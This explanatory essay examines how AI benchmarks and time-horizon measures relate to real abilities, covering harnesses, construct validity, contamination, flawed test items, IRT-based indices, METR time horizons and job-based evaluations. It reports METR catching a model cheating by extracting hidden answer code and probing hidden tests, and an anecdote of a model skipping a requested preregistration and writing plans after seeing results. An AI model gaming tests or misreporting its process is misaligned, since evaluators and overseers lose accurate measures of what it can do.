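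A later study of the system appeared in *Science* in October 2026. This time the doctors could consult reference materials, namely textbooks and the internet, according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports scores of 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for the generalists on the 304 journal cases, and 80.3% and 46.8% respectively on 325 cases from a database of emergency patients who were then admitted to hospital.

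With their books, the doctors did nearly twice as well as those in the first study. The books may not account for all 16 points of the difference, because the first group answered only the newest cases and nobody randomly assigned doctors from the same pool to work with or without references. Some doctors with internet access may also have come across the published solutions. Even so, a lead of 47 points is too large to explain by a lack of reference books. The lead falls to about 34 points on the emergency cases, which were not chosen for a journal's teaching series.

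Both studies were simulations, and this probably favoured the AI. A doctor in a consulting room can notice that a patient limps, or that the patient hesitates before answering a question about alcohol. In the simulations everything arrived as text, the form in which a language model takes in most of its information, and clinicians had already examined the patient and recorded what they found. Nori and colleagues add that none of the journal's patients were healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none. The emergency cases probably don't allow that measurement either, since all those patients were ill enough for a hospital to admit them. Microsoft's next test, according to Lapid, will be in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital.

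### One model, two scores

Software can change a result even when no people are involved. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in a second harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working material.

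Most importantly, the second harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Suppose the model works out on its tenth move that the blue tile opens the door. If the harness passes on the moves but drops the reasoning, the model may have to work this out again on the eleventh move, or test the tile a second time. Wasted actions lower the score sharply because ARC-AGI-3 uses squared scoring. A player who finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. Astra's 62.7% could therefore reflect a modest loss of efficiency on every level, complete failure on some levels, or a mixture.

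OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true only of its higher score. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

For comparing Astra with models from other companies, ARC Prize is right. If one company's model runs in software that its developer designed and the others don't, part of the difference between them will come from the software. A developer could also tailor its software to a particular test, which a common harness prevents. (One could instead let every company bring its own harness, but that would be a contest between whole systems.)

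The comparison with people looks different because the human players in San Francisco remembered their thinking from one move to the next. A test that erased their memories after each move would be unfair, and the second harness brings Astra's conditions closer to theirs in this respect. The 62.7% may then be an example of Firestone's distinction, in which the conditions kept the model from showing an ability it had.

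The result can't be split into 37 points from the harness and 63 from the model, because the harness's contribution depends on the model. If the model couldn't work out the rules of a game, the same harness would only preserve its bad ideas.

### A person with a calculator

Since a harness can matter this much, testers have to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that developers often don't disclose how their products work inside, and that the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the bare model would also reveal little about a product that people use with search, instructions and other software attached. They add that the human brain has its own modules, and we don't require a separate test of each one before calling a person intelligent.

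They admit that if the harness counts, a model's intelligence depends on the software around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. It can also become unclear what the test measures. A system that looks up the date of a battle on the internet has shown that it can search, not that it remembers history.

Their reply is that people in the comparison should at least have the same tools that the testers expect the AI to use. This is fairer than giving the tools to only one side. It would have changed the first Microsoft study if the AI had been able to search the web. But it doesn't settle what counts as part of the system. It helps to ask what the extra software supplies. A harness that saves Astra's reasoning gives the model back its own work, as a notebook does for a person. A calculator or search engine supplies an answer that the user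 may have been unable to produce. A better score with saved reasoning is evidence of an ability that was already there, while a better score with a calculator or search engine may be evidence only that the user knows how to operate it.

People and AI systems can also need very different tools for a comparison to be equal. A harness written for a language model would be useless to an accountant, who relies instead on the spreadsheet she has refined over the years, her notes on the client and the colleague at the next desk. Mercor's study took away most of these aids. Testing a whole AI system against an isolated person will overstate the AI's relative ability, while testing a bare model, with no search and no memory between requests, against a professional in her own office will understate it.

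Studies can only go so far in giving people their usual tools, because those tools increasingly include AI. Nori and colleagues barred language models from the first Microsoft study partly for this reason. They wanted to measure the doctors' own ability rather than that of the software they might consult. On Mercor's scenarios, for example, an accountant with access to Claude Opus 5 could have scored 100% by submitting the model's answers without reading them.

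## What a test score says about an ability

A driving test takes less than an hour. The examiner never sees the candidate drive through snow, or at night on a road she doesn't know, yet the licence covers both. This works reasonably well because people who can drive the test route can nearly always drive elsewhere. A benchmark score invites the same kind of inference:

1. The questions on the test are a fair sample of what some ability involves.
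2. People who pass the test have that ability.
3. The model passes the test.
4. So the model has that ability.

Even if people who pass a test have the ability it is meant to measure, it doesn't follow that a model which passes has it too. That conclusion requires the stronger claim that *anything* which passes has the ability. Most of the dispute is about that claim, but the questions can also be a poor sample of the ability, and a model's pass can be weaker evidence than it seems.

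### Whether the questions sample the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure traits such as conscientiousness directly, as they can measure height.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model removed off-topic papers, leaving 522, from which 29 specialists chose 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded what the makers wanted to measure, what tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they claimed afterwards.

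About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from easily available datasets, and others took some of their questions from them. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

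Questions borrowed from human exams can be a poor sample of the ability being tested. Many developers use AIME, an American mathematics exam, as a benchmark. Candidates can't use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do calculations with awkward numbers.

The review's figures describe what benchmark makers reported, and a benchmark with a poor write-up may still be a good test. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A test's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of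 logical reasoning in general.

One can also check validity with data, since two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in much the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say, but a model might answer "John" either because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

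The marking method mattered too. One comparison looked at pairs of benchmarks covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Whether both benchmarks in a pair used a language model as the marker predicted similar rankings better than whether both were described as measuring the same thing.

### Passing by another route

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Hans could do this when his trainer was away, so he didn't depend on signals from the trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had learned to read faces and stop tapping at the right moment, whereas a child who passed the same test would almost certainly have known some arithmetic.

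In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that tests designed for people rely on assumptions about how people arrive at answers. A medical exam may be a good test of doctors partly because no doctor can memorise millions of pages, so a candidate who does well must have understood a good deal. A language model may instead have seen the question before, seen enough similar questions to fill in the answer, or exploited an accidental pattern in the test.

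Mitchell and Martha Lewis looked for such routes in letter puzzles like "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" An earlier study had found that GPT-3 beat people, or came close, on several sets of analogy problems, including this kind. Lewis and Mitchell kept the puzzles but shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models in their study did substantially worse. Those models must have been relying partly on the ordinary alphabet.

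In another experiment, Mitchell's group asked o3 and two other models to state the rule behind each puzzle in ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC-AGI. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time. People did so about 90% of the time. If both sides solved 80 puzzles out of 100, the models would have found the intended rule in about 56 of them and the people in about 72, despite the equal scores. (A stated rule isn't proof of the rule someone used, since people can also be bad at explaining how they reached an answer.)

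A model can have an ability even if it solves problems differently from people. A calculator can multiply, though it uses a method that nobody uses on paper. Clever Hans's method was a problem because it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. So whether a model's method still works on problems outside the test matters more than whether people solve problems the same way.

### Whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty

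One reply to Mitchell is that if models find the same questions easy and hard as people do, a score on a sample of questions should be a fair guide to performance on the rest, however the models reach their answers. Romero and colleagues say there is sufficient evidence that the errors of people and AI systems are correlated, "provided we find a good proxy of difficulty".

In 2024, Lexin Zhou and others gave models simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, whose difficulty they could raise gradually. The models' success rate fell along a smooth S-shaped curve as the tasks got harder. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a similar curve when it sorted tasks by how long they take skilled people.

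This is good evidence that longer sums are harder than shorter ones for models as well as people, but much weaker evidence about how different kinds of task compare. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, while the average test-taker scored 60%. Yet Romero and colleagues report that leading models were beating specialists on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) observe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that even within mathematics, models could solve extremely hard college-level problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic.

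Requiring a good proxy also makes the claim hard to refute. If a measure of difficulty fails to predict a model's errors, a defender can always say it wasn't a good proxy. The measure is useful only if researchers choose it before anyone looks at the model's answers.

### Leaked questions and broken ones

The claim that the model passes looks like the safest step in the argument, since anyone can read the score. But a high score can come from contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can really answer 60% of questions of a certain kind, but a quarter of the test has leaked and the model remembers all of those answers. Its score will be

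$$0.25 \times 100\% + 0.75 \times 60\% = 70\%$$

A better competitor, with a real 68% and no leaked questions, would lose.

Contamination can happen without cheating, because people copy popular questions around the web and developers train models on the web. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower version, in which researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a famous benchmark until their methods fit that benchmark too closely. When other researchers wrote new questions similar to GSM8K's, performance dropped significantly, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a "canary string", an unusual sequence of characters that helps developers find a test in their training data and remove it.

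Questions can also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that runs a project's own tests to check a repair. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited, all of which models often failed. The auditors found flaws in 82 of them, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the 362 unaudited problems may also contain flaws. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, are broken. In mathematics, the research institute Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its own collection of very difficult questions.

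Such faults lower the highest score that anyone can honestly reach. Take an invented programming benchmark with 500 tasks, of which 100 have tests that demand a detail missing from the instructions, such as the exact name of a function. Barring lucky guesses, the ceiling is 80%. If a model solves 90% of tasks and programmers solve 70%, their scores will be

- model: $0.9 \times 80\% = 72\%$
- programmers: $0.7 \times 80\% = 56\%$

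The published scores shrink the gap from 20 points to 16, and they distort the failure rates more. The programmers actually fail three times as often as the model (30% against 10%), but the published scores make it look like 1.6 times (44% against 28%). If experienced engineers mark the programmers' work by hand and accept correct solutions that the automatic tests would reject, the programmers get their full 70%, which looks about equal to the model's 72% from the automatic tests.

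A score above the ceiling is a warning sign. A model that scored 88% on this benchmark would have supplied at least 40 missing details, most likely because it had seen the answers.

### Combining many scores

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by a co-author of the Oxford review, points out that users care whether a system can do the mathematics needed to file their taxes, not how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. If individual benchmarks are unreliable, using many of them should give a better estimate of that ability than using one.

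The simplest way to combine test scores is to average them, but a few unusual tests can dominate the average. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* covers ten benchmarks with public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader failed to do at least one thing people expect of a better model, such as lead consistently across tasks or stay ahead when a dataset is removed.

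Factor analysis looks instead for scores that rise and fall together. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, a hidden quantity, or factor, may lie behind both. With a single factor, the formula is

$$x_{mj} = \lambda_j f_m + e_{mj}$$

Here $x_{mj}$ is the standardised score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$, $f_m$ is the model's level on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and $e_{mj}$ is everything else that affects the score. Two benchmarks with $\lambda$ values of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

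Psychologists have long used this method to study human abilities, but Kearns warns that when it is applied to language models, the main factor is often a stand-in for size. Models differ enormously in size, and bigger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. Similarly, if someone measured vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size in children aged 5 to 15, all three would depend on one strong factor, age.

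Kearns's remedy, the structured capabilities model, explicitly treats an AI system's size as affecting its capabilities, which in turn produce its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis once the comparison took simplicity into account. It also predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size. However, using it requires knowing each AI system's size, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't publish.

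Model size may also explain a result from Desai and colleagues. They found that model rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks matched those on "knowledge" benchmarks about as closely as the rankings within each group matched one another. The benchmarks may not measure two separate abilities, or reasoning and knowledge may be quite different abilities that improve together as models grow. The second explanation remains possible because the study didn't remove the effect of a general dimension that may drive many scores, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge.

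### Item response theory and the Epoch index

A score of 80% on an easy test may be less impressive than 40% on a hard one. Item response theory, another method from psychology, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the chance that test-taker $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

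where $\theta_i$ is the test-taker's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With $a_j = 1$, it is 73% for someone one unit above the difficulty and 88% for someone two units above.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then estimated the capability of each model, and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, that best reproduced the scores. (The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.) Two models that never took the same test can be compared this way, as long as other models connect the tests. In the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented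 benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

The formula uses only the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so adding 10 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Somebody therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, explains that the public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

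These numbers look like IQs but mean something different. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average of a large sample of people, while an ECI of 130 puts a model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the ECI scale isn't based on people's scores, it can rank models but doesn't show whether any of them is above or below a person.

The index simplifies even as a ranking of models. Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully describe a model, and some Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an Effective Altruism forum, argues that the size of the steps on the index depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150.

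The index does predict a measure outside the scores used to build it, METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This gives the estimates some human meaning, all of which comes from METR's timings of people at work.

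### Annotating what each question demands

The results of factor analysis and item response theory depend on who took the tests. This is usually acceptable for people, because a population's abilities change slowly, but adding a new generation of models can change the results. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the questions themselves.

Their method, ADeLe, rates each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is, which helps to detect contamination, and how long it would take a competent person. The researchers wrote a description of each level, with examples, and GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters (an average of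 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The ratings show that many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability their makers wanted to measure, or also required abilities the makers hadn't mentioned.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by taking the questions where no other demand is higher than the one on that scale, and finding the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B reached 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions to the test would lower that percentage to below 40%. The ability estimate would stay at 4.3, because the model's success rate at each level would not change. The ability estimate depends much less on the mix of questions than the percentage does.

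The ratings can also be used to predict results on individual questions. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. Zhou and colleagues report that predictions from demand levels worked better on unfamiliar benchmarks than predictions by systems that had learned from the wording of the questions. Across the 15 models they studied, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning improved in models that work through a problem in steps.

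The scales still reflect human ideas about what makes a question demanding. The successful predictions are evidence that these demands affect models' performance too, and that evidence answers Mitchell better than a high score would. But the predictions don't show where people fall on the scales, so Romero and colleagues tried to tie ADeLe's levels to the world population.

### Putting people on the same scale

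It would be easy to enter people's scores into the ECI as if they were another model, and the computer would give them a number. The number would mean little without measurement invariance, which requires a test to work the same way for both groups. A person and a model with the same ability must have the same chance of success on every item:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{ability}, \text{person}) = P(\text{success} \mid \text{ability}, \text{model})$$

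Here is an invented test that fails this condition:

| Item | Person's chance of success | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzle | 73% | 27% |
| Short story question | 50% | 50% |
| Graduate chemistry question | 27% | 73% |

The person and the model both average 50%, so they appear equally able by a simple count of right answers. The model leads by 62% to 38% if the grid puzzle is removed, and the person leads by the same margin if the chemistry question is removed instead. The test designer's choice of items therefore determines who wins, and testing more models would never reveal this.

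To check for invariance, researchers would need people's and models' answers to the same items under comparable conditions, because average scores don't show who missed which item. They would estimate each item's difficulty and slope separately for the two groups and look for items that behave alike in both. Such items could link the two scales, but the comparison would cover only the abilities those items test. Only 32% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared results with any human baseline.

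Existing results show that a single scale can fail badly. Under the ECI's formula, whoever has the higher ability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. The average test-taker scored twenty times as high as o3 on ARC-AGI-2, so the formula implies that this person would also be expected to score higher than o3 in graduate physics.

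## From single tasks to long projects and whole jobs

A museum curator may spend a morning writing the label for one vase. Writing the label is a task, a piece of work with a clear instruction and a result that someone can judge on its own. Putting on the exhibition that includes the vase is a project, made up of many tasks over weeks or months. These tasks depend on one another, so a loan cancelled in March changes the floor plan in May. Being the curator is a job, which continues after the exhibition closes.

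Part of a curator's job is deciding what is worth exhibiting. She deals with lenders who don't say exactly what they want and colleagues who have their own plans. She has to remember that one collector took offence years ago and must be telephoned, never emailed. If a vase breaks, she has to answer for it. Benchmarks leave most of this out because their tasks have to start from fixed materials and end with a score. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in a real workplace it is sometimes unclear what needs doing at all, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

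### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known attempt to get from short tasks to long ones is the time horizon, from the testing nonprofit METR. The calculation has five steps:

1. Assemble a set of tasks, mostly in software, that a program can mark.
2. Have skilled people do them, and record how long each task takes.
3. Run the model on every task, several times.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
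5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

The hours in the result refer to how long a task takes a person. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes, and the figure doesn't mean it can work for five hours without supervision.

The curve in step 4 is the S-shaped one from item response theory, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. If $t$ is the length of a task, $h$ the 50% horizon and $k$ the steepness of the curve, the chance of success $P$ is

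$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^k$$

The second form gives the odds of success. METR's early estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

$$4 = \left(\frac{289}{27}\right)^k, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 10.7} \approx 0.585$$

For a one-hour task, the odds of success are then $(289/60)^{0.585} \approx 2.5$, or a 71% chance, so a model with a horizon of almost five hours would fail nearly three in ten one-hour tasks. This calculation only illustrates how the two published values fit together. The 71% is an average over one-hour tasks, and the model might always solve some of them and never solve others.

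With this value of $k$, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. Because this slope is gentle, the horizon is very sensitive to the required success rate. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. At 99%, the formula gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure isn't believable because 99% is too far from the two fitted points, but a business that needs 99% success can't rely much on the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes either.

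### A rising trend with wide margins

Lee lists METR's estimates at 50% success: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate doubled about every 4.7 months. The older estimate of the doubling time, which covers the years since 2019, was seven months. A METR staff member published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. The following month, they admitted on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that their forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

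The margins of error are very wide, though. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The interval is this wide because METR has too few tasks that the model fails. To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had.

Harder tasks are difficult to add because somebody has to time people on them. Timing three people on each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work. Few of the long tasks therefore have measured human times. METR estimates the rest, so a model's horizon on long tasks depends partly on those estimates.

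Cheating can matter more than either of these. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated.

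Counting a run in which the model cheats as a failure gives the lowest possible value, and counting it as a success gives the highest. Counting it as a failure seems better for a measure of software engineering, since stealing the answer is a different skill. But this may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. The only good remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task.

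In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the set. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

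The update also covers work that no program can grade. In one exercise, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below". Those two statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

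METR isn't fully independent of the companies it tests. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, but it accepts free computing credits from the big AI developers, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could edit the summary of METR's (2026) evaluation of Opus 5.5, which used five tasks, including a contest in training a small language model. These arrangements are a reason for caution about the wording. However, OpenAI approved a post that reported record levels of cheating, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to suppress bad news.

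### The same measure on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company on their own. In October, the success rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Both rates are much lower than one would expect from a system with a time horizon of a working week.

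In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's data and similar data from Google that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear assignments and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and he says the gap is widening.

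The OpenAI figures can be put through METR's own formula. If each band of tasks is represented by a middle length of about 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the implied horizons are roughly these:

| Month (2026) | Success, 2–4 h | Success, 4–8 h | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

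Two data points per month give only a crude curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the bands, but October's is close to Naam's. The table also shows why people can disagree about how fast the same agents are improving. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks that they used to fail, but remained unreliable on short ones.

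Much of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might count as twenty hours by METR's measure. That would explain most of the gap between 2 hours 13 minutes and a 40-hour week, leaving a factor of about two. Naam's factors of 33 and 41 would shrink to three or four. Calling the chart "wrong" is therefore too strong, but anyone who takes "a working week" to mean a week of their own experienced colleague's time will be badly misled.

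Success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that some assignments look complete but turn out to need a lot of correction. In an office, someone has to notice such errors, whereas a benchmark's scoring program catches a wrong answer immediately.

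### Paid work, judged by people

Two benchmarks use work of the kind that people are paid to do, and they gave very different impressions of the agents of 2025.

OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task produces something a client could use, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Margondai and colleagues report that in OpenAI's first results, from 2025, the graders rated the best model as good as the expert or better in just under half of the tasks. That was roughly three times the result of the previous year's models. OpenAI has since reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2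 use a second, internal version of the test, whose results outsiders cannot check.

The measure counts ties in the model's favour, so 50% isn't the point of equality. If graders call a fifth of the comparisons a tie, two equally good professionals would each score 60%. The best model in the first results scored below 60%, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored above it. But the graders sometimes disagreed, and OpenAI was testing its own products alongside competitors'. Margondai and colleagues also object to the popular claim that models do these tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people, because it leaves out the time someone spends explaining the task and checking the result.

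*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, from architectural drawings to animation and video games. Evaluators compared each agent's files with the original freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. This result predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra by most of a year, so it doesn't show how current agents would do, but the gap between it and GDPval's "just under half" from the same autumn is worth explaining.

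Task length explains some of the difference. GDPval tasks took experts about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects took nearly 29 hours. On the illustrative curve for Opus 4.5, increasing the length from 7 hours to 29 would lower the chance of success from 45% to 26%, which is still ten times the actual score on the freelance projects.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the type of output. Most GDPval tasks produce documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models handle well. An animation has to look right in motion, and an agent that can't watch its own video can't see that a character's arm passes through a table.

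Marking projects as a whole is also a strict test. Suppose a project has eight parts and the client rejects everything if one part is unusable. An agent that gets each part right 63% of the time, independently, would pass only 2.5% of projects. Someone who tested the parts separately would call the same agent fairly capable. The stricter test is the relevant one for a client who has paid for a finished game, but the agent may still be very useful to a freelancer who wants help with individual parts.

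Neither benchmark includes a client who answers questions or changes her mind. The instructions are complete from the start, which is rare in paid work and probably helps the AI. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but still has trouble working out what the user wants. Tests with complete instructions would mostly hide this weakness.

### Choosing a question and keeping a shop

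Research is a hard test of project work because much of the skill lies in deciding what would count as an answer. A strict version would give agents the question behind an unpublished paper, so that they couldn't have seen the result in training, and have the paper's authors judge their work. Agents might do all the engineering well and still produce a result that the authors reject.

Such a test would need many papers. If the authors rejected two results out of two, the Wilson interval for the agents' true chance of success would still reach 66%. The authors might also prefer answers that resemble their own.

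Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, describes a less formal trial in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to find an open question in his field and write a paper on it. The model chose to study what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company, found public data from Colorado and Britain, and did the analysis. Mollick thought the design was clever and the result was close to a real contribution. However, the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister its plans, but it didn't, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. Nobody has fully checked the findings, including Mollick, who spent less than an hour on the project.

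Extra time can help people more than it helps agents. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on research-engineering tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old and current ones would surely do better, but the reversal is a reason not to project a result from an afternoon's work onto a week's.

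Running a business takes longer still, and mistakes accumulate. In Vending-Bench, a deliberately simple simulation of a small business, every model tested in 2025 had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. These loops had no clear connection to the limit on how much text a model can take in, so raising that limit alone would probably not have prevented them.

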